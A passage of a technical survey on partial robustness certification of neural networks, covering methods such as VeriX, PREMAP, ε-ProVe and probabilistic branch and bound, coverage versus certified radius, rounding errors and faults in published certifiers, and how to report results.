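The cylinder is infinitely long, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part within the pixel limits and compute a lower bound on its volume. With 450 of 3,072 components on CIFAR-10, the median volume was 10⁷⁰⁶ times that of ANCER's ellipsoids, or about 1.7 times per feature. They left out ANCER's memory, which can only favor ANCER in this comparison. On SVHN, which 150 components describe well, the factor was 10²⁴⁵³. Discarding components also removes some information, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 87.8% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 91.4% on SVHN.

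### Combining balls around neighbouring inputs

Irregular regions can also help certify a larger ball around the original input. If the certified balls around two inputs overlap, the prediction is the same throughout both, so their union is certified too. In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) look for neighbours whose balls together contain a larger ball around the original input. The result is an ordinary certified radius, which can be compared directly with ε.

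In the running example, CROWN, a one-pass certifier, proves every budget below 2 at the original input, x = 0. It proves every budget below 3 at both x = −1 and x = 1. The ball around −1 covers the interval between −4 and 2, and the ball around 1 covers the interval between −2 and 4. Each alone gives a radius of 3 − 1 = 2 around 0, which is no improvement. Together they cover the interval between −4 and 4, so the certified radius doubles to 4.

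With more than one feature, the gain is smaller because the union is narrowest where the two spheres cross. If the neighbours lie on opposite sides of the input at distances d₂ and d₃ and their balls have radii r₂ and r₃, the spheres cross at a distance of

√( (d₂(r₃² − d₃²) + d₃(r₂² − d₂²)) / (d₂ + d₃) )

from the input. Two neighbours at distance 1 with radii of 3 now give √8, or about 2.83. To go further, more balls would have to cover the whole crossing, and the number of balls needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Cullen and colleagues therefore stop at two neighbours. They also have a variant with one neighbour that uses the pixel limits, because the nearest uncertified point may not be a permitted image.

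They apply the method to randomized smoothing, using gradient ascent to find the neighbours. On Tiny-ImageNet, they report a larger radius for more than 80% of the images and an average gain of 5%. Standard smoothing took 0.12 seconds per image, while using one neighbour took 1.1 to 2.9 seconds and using two took 5.6 to 8.0, depending on how they computed the gradient.

If the probabilities were known exactly, a single neighbour could not increase a smoothing radius. Moving the input by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ, so the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) grows by at most d, and subtracting the distance to the neighbour cancels any gain. If one neighbour appears to help without pixel limits, sampling error must have made the estimate too low at the original image or too high at the neighbour. Keeping the best of many neighbours favours overestimates, and the published algorithm computes confidence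 bounds at each point without correcting for the number of points it tries. This objection does not apply to two neighbours on opposite sides, or to the variant with pixel limits.

### Letting only some features vary

Some attackers can change only part of the input, such as the pixels behind a scratch on a lens. A certificate for this case divides the features into a fixed set A and a free set B. It guarantees that the prediction holds when each feature in B changes by at most ε and those in A stay the same. In the ℓ∞ norm, this region is a box with a tolerance of ε for the free features and 0 for the rest. The box is a flat slice of the perturbation ball, so the certificate does not cover attackers who can also change a fixed pixel, including those in the previous sections who can choose any five pixels to change.

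Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, use this guarantee to explain predictions. The fixed set A is the explanation, because its values are enough to determine the prediction, whatever the other features do within ε. Their tool, VeriX, builds it one feature at a time:

1. Start with A and B empty, and choose an order for the features.
2. Take the next feature. Ask a verifier whether the prediction holds when this feature and everything in B vary by up to ε, with all other features at their original values.
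3. If the verifier finds a proof, add the feature to B.
4. If it finds a counterexample, add the feature to A and keep the counterexample.
5. Repeat from the second step until every feature is in A or B.

In the worked example by Wu and colleagues, an input has nine features. The verifier proves that features 1, 2 and 3 can vary together without changing the prediction, but finds a counterexample when feature 4 varies too. Feature 4 goes into A, the set of fixed features, and the search continues with 1, 2, 3 and 5. At the end, A contains features 4, 5 and 8, and the other six are free. Each fixed feature has a counterexample, an input showing how changing that feature along with free ones alters the prediction.

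If the network is robust at ε, all features end up in B and the explanation is empty, so a useful explanation requires an ε at which the full proof fails. In the two-feature example at ε = 0.5, feature x₁ must stay fixed and x₂ can vary.

Explanations can include pixels that look unimportant. VeriX's explanation of a handwritten 2 contains parts of the black background as well as the white stroke. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network can rule out a 0 or a 3 only if certain pixels are not white. Tools that highlight only the most prominent segments would omit such pixels, and they don't prove that the highlighted ones are enough.

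No feature in A can join B on its own, but testing the features in a different order might produce a smaller A. For example, with three features, ε = 1 and the margin 1 − 0.9x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.4x₃, testing x₁ first uses up most of the margin, so x₂ and x₃ must both stay fixed. If x₁ is tested last, only x₁ must stay fixed. VeriX therefore ranks the features by how sensitive the network is to each. Finding the smallest possible explanation is usually too slow for large networks and inputs.

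VeriX makes one verifier call per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image. At one minute per call, a single explanation would take about 13 hours. If a call times out, the user can put the feature into A. The guarantee still holds, but A may be larger than necessary.

*Faster Verified Explanations* (December 2025) caches proved branches between queries. Each query includes new inputs, as a move to a larger budget does, so a verifier has to bound a cached branch again before relying on it, but can skip the splits that produced the branch.

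Targeting one rival class also makes the queries easier. The fixed features then only have to keep that class from outscoring the original one, so each query checks one margin instead of K − 1. If fixing a set of features rules out every rival, it also rules out the chosen one, so the smallest targeted explanation is never larger than the smallest general one.

When a one-pass certifier fails on the whole ball, its linear bound can still produce a free set without any further verifier calls. The bound holds throughout the ball, so it also holds when only the features in B vary, and then only their coefficients can lower it. Suppose the bound is 0.5 at the original input, ε is 0.1, and the bound has 100 coefficients of size 0.05 and 684 of size 0.005. Its minimum over the whole ball is 0.5 − 0.842 = −0.342, so the certifier returns "undecided", and PEC reports a radius of 0.059. But any set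 of pixels whose coefficient sizes add up to less than 5 can vary by the full 0.1. The user can free all 684 pixels with small coefficients and 31 of the others, which leaves 69 fixed. With several rivals, the free set must pass this test for each one.

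## Measuring how much of the ball has been proved

Coverage is the fraction of the perturbation ball's volume that lies in the certified subset. It equals the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from the perturbation ball is in the subset. Coverage measures the whole subset, whatever its shape, while a certified radius describes only the largest ball inside the subset.

### Proving that a share of the ball is safe

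*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) defines a quantitative property as the claim that a network gives the desired output on at least a share p of a region's volume. Even with p = 1, this is slightly weaker than a full certificate, because a single wrong input has no volume. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls the task of computing this share "quantitative verification".

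To prove such a claim, a verifier needs an inner approximation of the safe set, meaning a set that contains no unsafe inputs. In the running example with the constant 1.5 instead of 3, the network at ε = 3 is correct for every x below 0.5, which is 58.3% of the ball. CROWN's lower bound on the margin proves this for every x below −0.75, so at least 37.5% of the ball is safe.

CROWN's lines also give an upper bound on the margin, 1.5 − (2/3)x, which is negative above x = 2.25. The inputs up to 2.25 are therefore an outer approximation, a set that contains every safe input, and they fill 87.5% of the ball. Being in this set doesn't prove an input safe, since the network errs on every input in it above 0.5, but the set's size limits how much of the ball can be safe. Together, the two sets prove that at least 30% of the ball is safe and refute the claim that at least 90% is. They don't settle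 whether at least 50% is safe, although it is.

### PREMAP: adding safe polytopes where most volume is missing

PREMAP enlarges an inner approximation by splitting the region and finding a safe polytope in each piece. It works on box-shaped regions such as an ℓ∞ ball:

1. Compute the safe polytope given by the linear lower bounds on the margins.
2. Adjust the slopes of the lower lines to increase the polytope's volume.
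3. Sample random inputs from the piece to estimate its missing volume, which is the volume that the network classifies correctly minus the volume of the polytope.
4. Take the piece with the most missing volume, split it in two, and repeat the first three steps on both halves.
5. Stop when the polytopes reach a target volume or after a set number of rounds, and return their union.

A user can stop the search at any time, because every polytope found so far is safe. The pieces don't overlap, so the total proved volume is the sum of the polytopes' volumes. A piece where the network is nearly always wrong has little safe volume left to find, so PREMAP doesn't split it, whereas an ordinary verifier would keep splitting there.

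In the example with the constant 1.5, PREMAP needs only one split, at x = 0. The bound for the left half is positive throughout. In the right half, CROWN's rule gives ReLU(x − 1) a lower line of slope 1, so the bound is −0.5 everywhere and proves nothing. A slope of 0 maximises the volume and gives the bound 0.5 − x, which proves every x below 0.5 in that half. The union of the proved regions is therefore exactly the safe set.

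On larger networks the optimiser needs a gradient, but a count of sampled inputs inside the polytope changes in jumps. Zhang and colleagues therefore pass each input's smallest bound through a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. The smoothed count also shows how close an empty polytope is to containing some of the samples. To choose which coordinate to split, PREMAP tries each one and compares the smoothed counts. On control tasks, using the smoothed count instead of the direct count reduced the number of polytopes by 44% and the time by 51% on average.

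Trying all 784 coordinates of an MNIST image would take too much memory, so for MNIST PREMAP splits on neurons and chooses the one whose sign divides the piece most evenly. In deeper layers, the boundary between a neuron's "on" and "off" inputs is not flat, so it cannot be a side of a polytope. Zhang and colleagues accept any flat cut between the neuron's linear bounds. A sound union requires stricter cuts that leave out the inputs where the neuron's sign is uncertain, because each polytope's bounds are computed assuming one sign.

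PREMAP was tested on perturbations of an MNIST image, using a six-layer network with 100 neurons per hidden layer. The target was to cover 75% of the safe set. In the last two columns, PREMAP also optimises the multipliers β that bring the signs of the split neurons into the bounds.

| Budget ε | Share of safe set, without β | Seconds | Share of safe set, with β | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 100% | 3 | 100% | 3 |
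| 0.07 | 75.2% | 131 | 75.6% | 29 |
| 0.08 | 75.1% | 306 | 75.1% | 218 |
| 0.09 | 16.5% | 507 | 75.1% | 366 |

These shares are relative to the estimated volume of the safe set. They equal the coverage of the ball only if the network is right almost everywhere in the ball.

In a second test, the attacker could set the pixels in a small patch to any value. With the patch in the centre of the image, PREMAP covered the whole safe set in 3 seconds when the patch was 3 × 3, but only 43% of it in 514 seconds when the patch was 4 × 4. For a 7 × 7 patch in the corner, where pixels probably matter less to the prediction, it covered 86% in 6 seconds.

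At a budget of 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported two polytopes covering 100% of the ball after 3 seconds. PREMAP estimates coverage from random samples, which can easily miss an unproved corner in 784 dimensions. An exact 100% would be a full proof, apart from sets with no volume. To rule out a missed corner, a user would have to minimise the linear bounds over each piece, as an ordinary verifier does.

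For controllers with few inputs, the result is easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues set out to prove that three networks choose the right action in at least 90% of a given set of situations:

- A network that advises pilots should report no conflict when the two aircraft are moving apart vertically. PREMAP reached 90.8% in 5.6 seconds.
- A controller that balances a pole on a cart should push left. PREMAP reached 90.0% in 12.1 seconds.
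- A controller for a simulated moon lander in rapid descent should fire the main engine. PREMAP reached 90.0% in 429 seconds.

PREMAP's soundness proof assumes exact volumes, but the method estimates them from samples and stops once the estimate reaches the target. This stopping rule favours overestimates, so when the result is 90.0%, the true share of the ball proved could be slightly lower.

### ε-ProVe: labelling boxes from samples

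Listing every safe input exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3SAT problem. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, propose a faster method, ε-ProVe, that relies on samples instead of bounds. (The ε in its name is the smallest edge length of a box and has nothing to do with the adversarial budget.) It handles each box as follows:

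1. Run the network on n random inputs from the box.
2. If every margin is at least 0, label the box safe. If every margin is negative, label it unsafe.
3. Otherwise, split the box and repeat, down to a minimum size.

The guarantee relies on Wilks's result, which PT-LiRPA also uses. Marzari and colleagues sample 3,500 random inputs per box. If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the probability that all 3,500 miss the unsafe part is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. They state that, with up to 10,000 labelled boxes, there is at least a 99.9% chance that every box labelled safe is at most 0.5% unsafe.

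A strict version would count every box that ε-ProVe tests, because each test is another chance to accept a bad box. The ε-ProVe experiments allow at most 18 successive splits, so there can be up to 524,287 boxes, and the confidence is still about 98.7%.

The guarantee limits the unsafe share of each box but doesn't establish that any box is entirely safe, so the boxes are not a certified subset. When Marzari and colleagues checked 252 "safe" boxes with an exact method, two contained errors, in 0.031% and 0.049% of their volume. They give the limit as 0.05%, but their settings guarantee only 0.5%.

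On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe labelled 78.5% of the region safe in 0.4 seconds. An exact method took almost four hours to find the true share, 79.1%. On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe labelled 97.5% safe in 27 seconds, while sampling a million random inputs gave an estimate of 99.3% in 0.6 seconds. Sampling is therefore faster for a user who wants only the share, but ε-ProVe's boxes also show where the safe inputs are.

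Marzari and colleagues also guarantee that the boxes will cover a minimum share of the safe set, but this minimum shrinks quickly as inputs are added. If the safe set consists of boxes whose edges are at least k times the minimum length, ε-ProVe finds at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, that is 64% with two inputs and 0.7% with 22. ε-ProVe does much better in practice. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, it labelled 64.7% of the region safe, while sampling estimated that 67.6% was safe.

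### Probabilistic branch and bound

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, replace the samples with proved bounds. Their algorithm maintains a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a random input is safe, starting at 0 and 1. It takes the most probable boxes first and uses CROWN to compute lower and upper bounds on the margin over each one. If these bounds show that the margin is never negative, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower limit. If they show that the margin is always negative, it subtracts that probability from the upper limit. Otherwise, it splits the box.

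The table shows the example one split at a time, with the constant 1.5, ε = 3 and uniformly random inputs. The true share is 58.3%.

| Step | New result | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound [−3, 3] | undecided | 0% | 100% |
| Split at 0 | [−3, 0] is safe | 50% | 100% |
| Split at 1.5 | [1.5, 3] is unsafe | 50% | 75% |
| Split at 0.75 | [0.75, 1.5] is unsafe | 50% | 62.5% |
| Split at 0.375 | [0, 0.375] is safe | 56.25% | 62.5% |

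Both limits are valid at every step. The algorithm counts only whole boxes, so it counts nothing in the first pass, although CROWN's linear bound already proves 37.5% of the interval. PREMAP would keep that part. But the probability of a box is easy to calculate exactly, apart from rounding error, while PREMAP has to estimate the volume of its polytopes.

The algorithm works with any input distribution that has a formula for the probability of a box, not just the uniform distribution. A user who knows that a sensor's errors are normally distributed can therefore give small errors more weight. If the normal errors are correlated, the user adds a linear layer before the network to turn independent errors into correlated ones.

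Boetius and colleagues ran the algorithm on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. It answered a set of robustness questions about ACAS Xu in 21 seconds each on average. SpaceScanner, an earlier sound method, averaged 33 minutes when its developers ran it on faster hardware. Boetius and colleagues report that their algorithm also compares favourably with ε-ProVe, even though their algorithm's limits hold with certainty. All their test networks have eight inputs or fewer. On their hardest benchmark, which checks the fairness of income predictions, the algorithm solved seven of eight problems within an hour.

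### When coverage and radius disagree

In high dimensions, a certified subset can have a large radius but almost no coverage. If a certifier proves an ℓ∞ ball whose radius is 99% of the budget, its coverage in 784 dimensions is 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.04%. More than half of the perturbation ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of its radius, so coverage gives little information about perturbations even slightly smaller than the budget.

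The opposite also happens. Suppose there is one rival, and its linear bound has equal weights on all n inputs and reaches 0 at half the budget from the centre. With suitable signs, the unproved inputs are those whose changes Δ₁, …, Δₙ add up to at least nε/2. For a random input from the ball, the changes are independent, have mean 0 and lie between −ε and ε. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sum of such variables reaches t:

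P(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (n(2ε)²)).

With t = nε/2, the right side is exp(−n/8), which is e⁻⁹⁸ for n = 784. The linear bound has therefore proved all but less than 10⁻⁴² of the ball, yet the certified radius is only ε/2. If the network errs in the unproved part, an attacker can get there by moving every pixel just over ε/2 in the right direction. Random sampling would practically never find that part, so ε-ProVe would label the whole ball safe.

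The same calculation for a hyperplane at distance d gives exp(−nd²/(2ε²)). In 784 dimensions, the unproved share is still below 2% when d is a tenth of the budget ε. For a bound with equal weights, coverage in that many dimensions is nearly all or nothing. By the normal approximation, it rises from under 1% to over 99% as the hyperplane moves from 0.05ε on one side of the original image to 0.05ε on the other.

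Coverage also depends on how the bound's weights are spread across the pixels. If the bound depends on a single pixel and reaches 0 when that pixel changes by half the budget, a quarter of the ball is unproved.

In the original running example at ε = 5, CROWN's bound proves the left half of the interval but not the original input, so the certified radius is 0 and the coverage is 50%. No other slope for the lower line of ReLU(x − 1) covers more in a single pass. Slope 1 gives the bound (2/5)x − 1, which proves the inputs from 2.5 to 5, so a user who keeps both bounds has proved 75% of the interval, although the certified radius is still 0.

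| Proved set | Inputs | Certified radius | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball with 99% of the budget | 784 | 0.99ε | 0.04% |
| Equal weights, hyperplane at ε/2 | 784 | 0.5ε | above 1 − 10⁻⁴² |
| One pixel, hyperplane at ε/2 | 784 | 0.5ε | 75% |
| Equal weights, hyperplane at ε/10 | 784 | 0.1ε | above 98% |
| Running example at ε = 5, CROWN's lines | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| The same, with both slopes | 1 | 0 | 75% |

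### Choosing the measure

Coverage is the right measure when disturbances are random rather than chosen to cause an error, as is typical for a controller with a few noisy sensors. With few inputs, a verifier can cover most of the region, and the uncovered part is large enough to examine. Coverage should be measured as probability under the actual distribution of the disturbances, since regions of equal volume may not be equally likely.

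A controller also makes many decisions in a row. If each one is safe with probability 99% and the disturbances are independent, 100 decisions are all safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Independence is a strong assumption, because each action affects the next state, and the controller may steer the system into the part of the region that the proof doesn't cover.

The certified radius is the right measure when an attacker chooses the input. In the table, the ball with 0.04% coverage guarantees that no attack up to 99% of the budget succeeds. The bound with equal weights at ε/10 covers more than 98% of the volume, but gives that guarantee only up to a tenth of the budget.

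## Checking and reporting a partial result

A radius or a coverage figure is only as reliable as the certifier that produced it, and certifiers can contain mistakes. Three checks need nothing more than the network and an attack:

1. Run the network on the original input and compare its prediction with the correct label.
2. Attack the certified subset.
3. Attack the unproved part of the ball.

Checking that the network predicts the correct label comes first because it takes only one evaluation of the network. Many certifiers use whichever class the network predicts as the class to certify. If that prediction is wrong, even a sound certificate proves only that the network gives the same wrong label throughout the subset.

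To attack the certified subset, a user can run PGD but move the point back into the subset, rather than just the ball, after each step. Inputs close to a hyperplane are good starting points because the proved margin is smallest there. A single successful attack reveals an error in the certifier, its arithmetic or the way it read the network. A failed attack does not prove that the certifier is sound, as the planted errors in SoundnessBench show.

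A stricter test compares the linear bound with the true margin at many inputs in the ball. Suppose a bug changes the bound in the running example at ε = 3 from 1 − (2/3)x to 2.5 − (2/3)x. No attack can reveal this bug, because the network never makes a mistake. But at x = 0 the faulty bound is 2.5, which exceeds the true margin of 2, so it is not a valid lower bound.

Finding a counterexample in the unproved part shows that robustness fails at ε. If the search finds none, the verdict stays "undecided". A good place to start searching is the input where the linear bound is lowest. With the constant 1.5 instead of 3, that input is x = 3, where the margin is −0.5. Bisecting between this counterexample and the original input gives a counterexample closer to the original, at x = 0.5.

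### How rounding can break a proof

The proofs behind linear bounds assume real numbers, but computers usually round each result to about 7 or 16 significant digits. Suppose a computer kept only three decimal places. It would store the slope 2/3 as 0.667, and the bound in the running example would become 1 − 0.667x. At x = −3 this equals 3.001, which is above the true margin of 3, so the proof no longer holds. Lowering the constant to 0.999 fixes this, but the certified subset then ends at about 1.498 instead of 1.5.

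Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for counterexamples just inside certified radii and found them for linear classifiers, network verifiers and randomized smoothing. A linear classifier's robust radius has an exact formula, so any counterexample inside the computed radius must come from rounding. On random linear classifiers, the search succeeded in about half the cases once there were enough inputs, since rounding is about as likely to raise the computed radius as to lower it. The success rate dropped to about 5% when they also allowed for rounding in the size of the perturbation.

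They also tested a mixed-integer verifier on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons. For each image, they found a counterexample, then ran the verifier on the ball whose radius was exactly the distance to it. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the 9,671 balls (16%). This is a severe test because the counterexample lies right at the edge of the ball.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius has almost no downside, but no fixed margin is always enough. The rounding error depends on how large the numbers are and how many operations the computation uses. In an extreme linear classifier that Jin and colleagues constructed, the error was on the order of 1,000.

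Rounded interval arithmetic is sound. It stores each number as an interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation, and reports the lower end of the final radius. The attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded when this method was used. Jin and colleagues did not test it on neural networks or measure how much it slows the computation.

Even a correctly rounded bound describes a network computed in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds as it runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In real arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

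Rounding can also invalidate a counterexample. Manino and colleagues translated networks from the verifier competition into C code and reran the known counterexamples. For 2 of 208 properties, none of the counterexamples still worked. A user should therefore replay every counterexample on the software that will run the network.

### Faults in a published certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in a Lipschitz certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021. The certifier computes an upper bound L on the slope of each margin and certifies an ℓ2 budget of ε if every margin exceeds εL. If L is too small, the certifier can return false proofs.

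To obtain L, the certifier needs the norm of each layer's weight matrix M, which is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. It uses the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector v by MᵀM and measures how much M stretches the result. After each step, the method rescales v to length 1 by dividing it by its length. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to that length. For layers with small weights, the length can be smaller than 10⁻⁹, so v shrinks at every step and the computed norm is too low.

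Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an MNIST network with no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

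The other two faults affected rarer cases. When all the scores were equal, the certifier accepted the output at any ε, although the slightest change could alter the prediction. With extremely small weights, L rounded to 0, so every output passed.

Fixing the code would not be enough, because the power method approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early gives a value of L that is too small. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM n times, then takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the result's Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The table compares the two methods on a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1, whose norm is 2. The power method starts from the vector (1, 1).

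| Multiplications by MᵀM or replacements of M | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power method | 1.581 | 1.955 | 1.997 |
| Gram iteration | 2.236 | 2.031 | 2.001 |

The new certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a written specification. It calculates with exact fractions. When it rounds numbers to save time, it adds an upper bound on the resulting error, and it always rounds square roots up. The table shows the drawbacks of this approach on networks trained with Leino and colleagues' method.

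| Dataset | ε, ℓ2 norm | Certified share, original code | Certified share, verified code | Time to compute L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.76% | 95.74% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.70% | 83.65% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.42% | 46.12% | 19 hours |

The certifier computes L once per network and then takes about 8 milliseconds per output. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and assumes the network runs in real arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues leave closing this last gap to future work.

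### Verifying the code that runs the network

Software verifiers can in principle close that gap, because they analyse C code with its actual number formats. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, a tool returned a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. The last column gives wrong verdicts as a share of all "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts.

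| Tool | Correct | Wrongly "unsafe" | Wrongly "safe" | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 25% |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 42% |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 17% |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 25% |
| CPAChecker, 2LS and DIVINE together | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Most errors are false alarms, which waste time but do not lead anyone to trust an unsafe network. Only PeSCo returned false proofs. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they tested its released version without changes. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems and made ten errors, while the 2026 version solved 114 and made none, so a report should give the tool's version with each verdict.

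*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) separates finding a proof from checking it. A fast external solver can produce the bounds, and a smaller program in the proof assistant Lean checks them, so the user doesn't have to trust the solver. In a test on handwritten digits, a linear classifier labeled 349 of 360 inputs correctly, and the checker confirmed robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 for 318 of the 360. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds.

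Checked proofs are harder to obtain for larger networks. On 30 MNIST problems, the bounds computed in Lean proved 6, while an external solver with optimised slopes reported 13. The solver's other seven results are unchecked but may be correct. Modelling 32-bit arithmetic exactly is also slow. One step in the search for a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. The proof doesn't cover code that runs on a graphics processor.

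### Four figures that are easy to confuse

Papers on certification report several figures that can sound alike:

- **Share certified at a fixed ε.** This is the share of inputs with a proof for the whole ball. Some papers also require a correct prediction. On MNIST, that requirement lowers the verified certifier's share from 95.74% to 95.40%.
- **Average radius from one pass.** The certifier runs once per input at a fixed ε, so no radius can exceed ε.
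- **Average radius after a search.** This is the average of the largest budgets that the certifier can prove, and it does not depend on a preset ε.
- **Average coverage.** This is the average share of the ball's volume that the certifier has proved.

In the invented example below, certifiers A and B compute the same linear bounds for five inputs at ε = 0.1. A returns only success or failure, which counts as a radius of 0.1 or 0, while B also returns partial radii.

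| Input | A, one pass | B, one pass | A or B, after a search | Coverage from B's pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 98% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 72% |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.094 | 92% |

Both certifiers prove the full ball for two of the five inputs, so they tie at 40%. B's average radius from one pass is 75% higher, but a search removes the difference. PEC's advantage over Fast-Lin in average radius is also a one-pass difference. A third certifier that returned 0.07 for every input would match B's average without certifying any input at ε = 0.1.

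### Why a certified radius does not secure a model

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security, mainly because a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a certificate for every input. An image that an attacker has already altered can have one too. In a test with known labels, checking the original prediction catches such cases, but a deployed system has no labels to check against. The same applies to partial certificates.

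A full certificate is still useful in deployment if the attacker cannot change the image by more than ε. The unaltered image then lies within ε of the received image, so a proof for the whole ball around the received image shows that the attack did not change the prediction. A partial certificate does not show this, because the unaltered image may lie in the part of the ball that the proof does not cover.

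The attacker may also use a different norm from the one in the certificate. For a 784-pixel image, a certified ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/√784, or about 0.036, and neither radius is likely to cover a rotation of the image. For linear bounds computed over an ℓ∞ ball, PEC's distance formula gives both an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 radius without recomputing the bounds.

Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend limiting access to certificates. A list of unproved pieces reveals more than a single radius, although an attacker who has the network's weights can compute the same bounds.

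Cullen and colleagues accept that some protection is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. A claim such as "99% of the ball proved" carries the same risk unless the certified radius appears beside it.

### A model report for one input

The example uses the version of the running network in which a third neuron subtracts 10 · ReLU(x − 1.2) from the margin. At ε = 1.5, CROWN's lines bound the margin below by 1/4 − (11/6)x, which is positive for x below about 0.136. The bound is lowest at x = 1.5, where the actual margin is −2, so the network is not robust at this budget. Bisecting from there towards the original input leads to a counterexample at x = 1.3. A second pass at ε = 1.2 proves the network robust throughout that smaller ball.

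| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original input | x = 0, classified correctly with a margin of 2 |
| Norm | ℓ∞ (the same as ℓ2 for a single input) |
| ε tested | 1.5 |
| Verdict at ε | not robust |
| Certified subset | −1.5 to 1.2, from passes at ε = 1.5 and ε = 1.2; coverage 90% |
| Certified radius | 1.2 after both passes; 0.136 from the pass at ε = 1.5 alone |
| Smallest counterexample found | x = 1.3, at distance 1.3 |
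| Undecided remainder | 1.2 to 1.5, apart from the counterexamples found |
| Time limit | none; both passes finished |
| Arithmetic | exact fractions for the bounds and the network |

For a network on a computer, the last entry should give the certifier's number format and rounding method, the tool's version, and the software and hardware that run the network.
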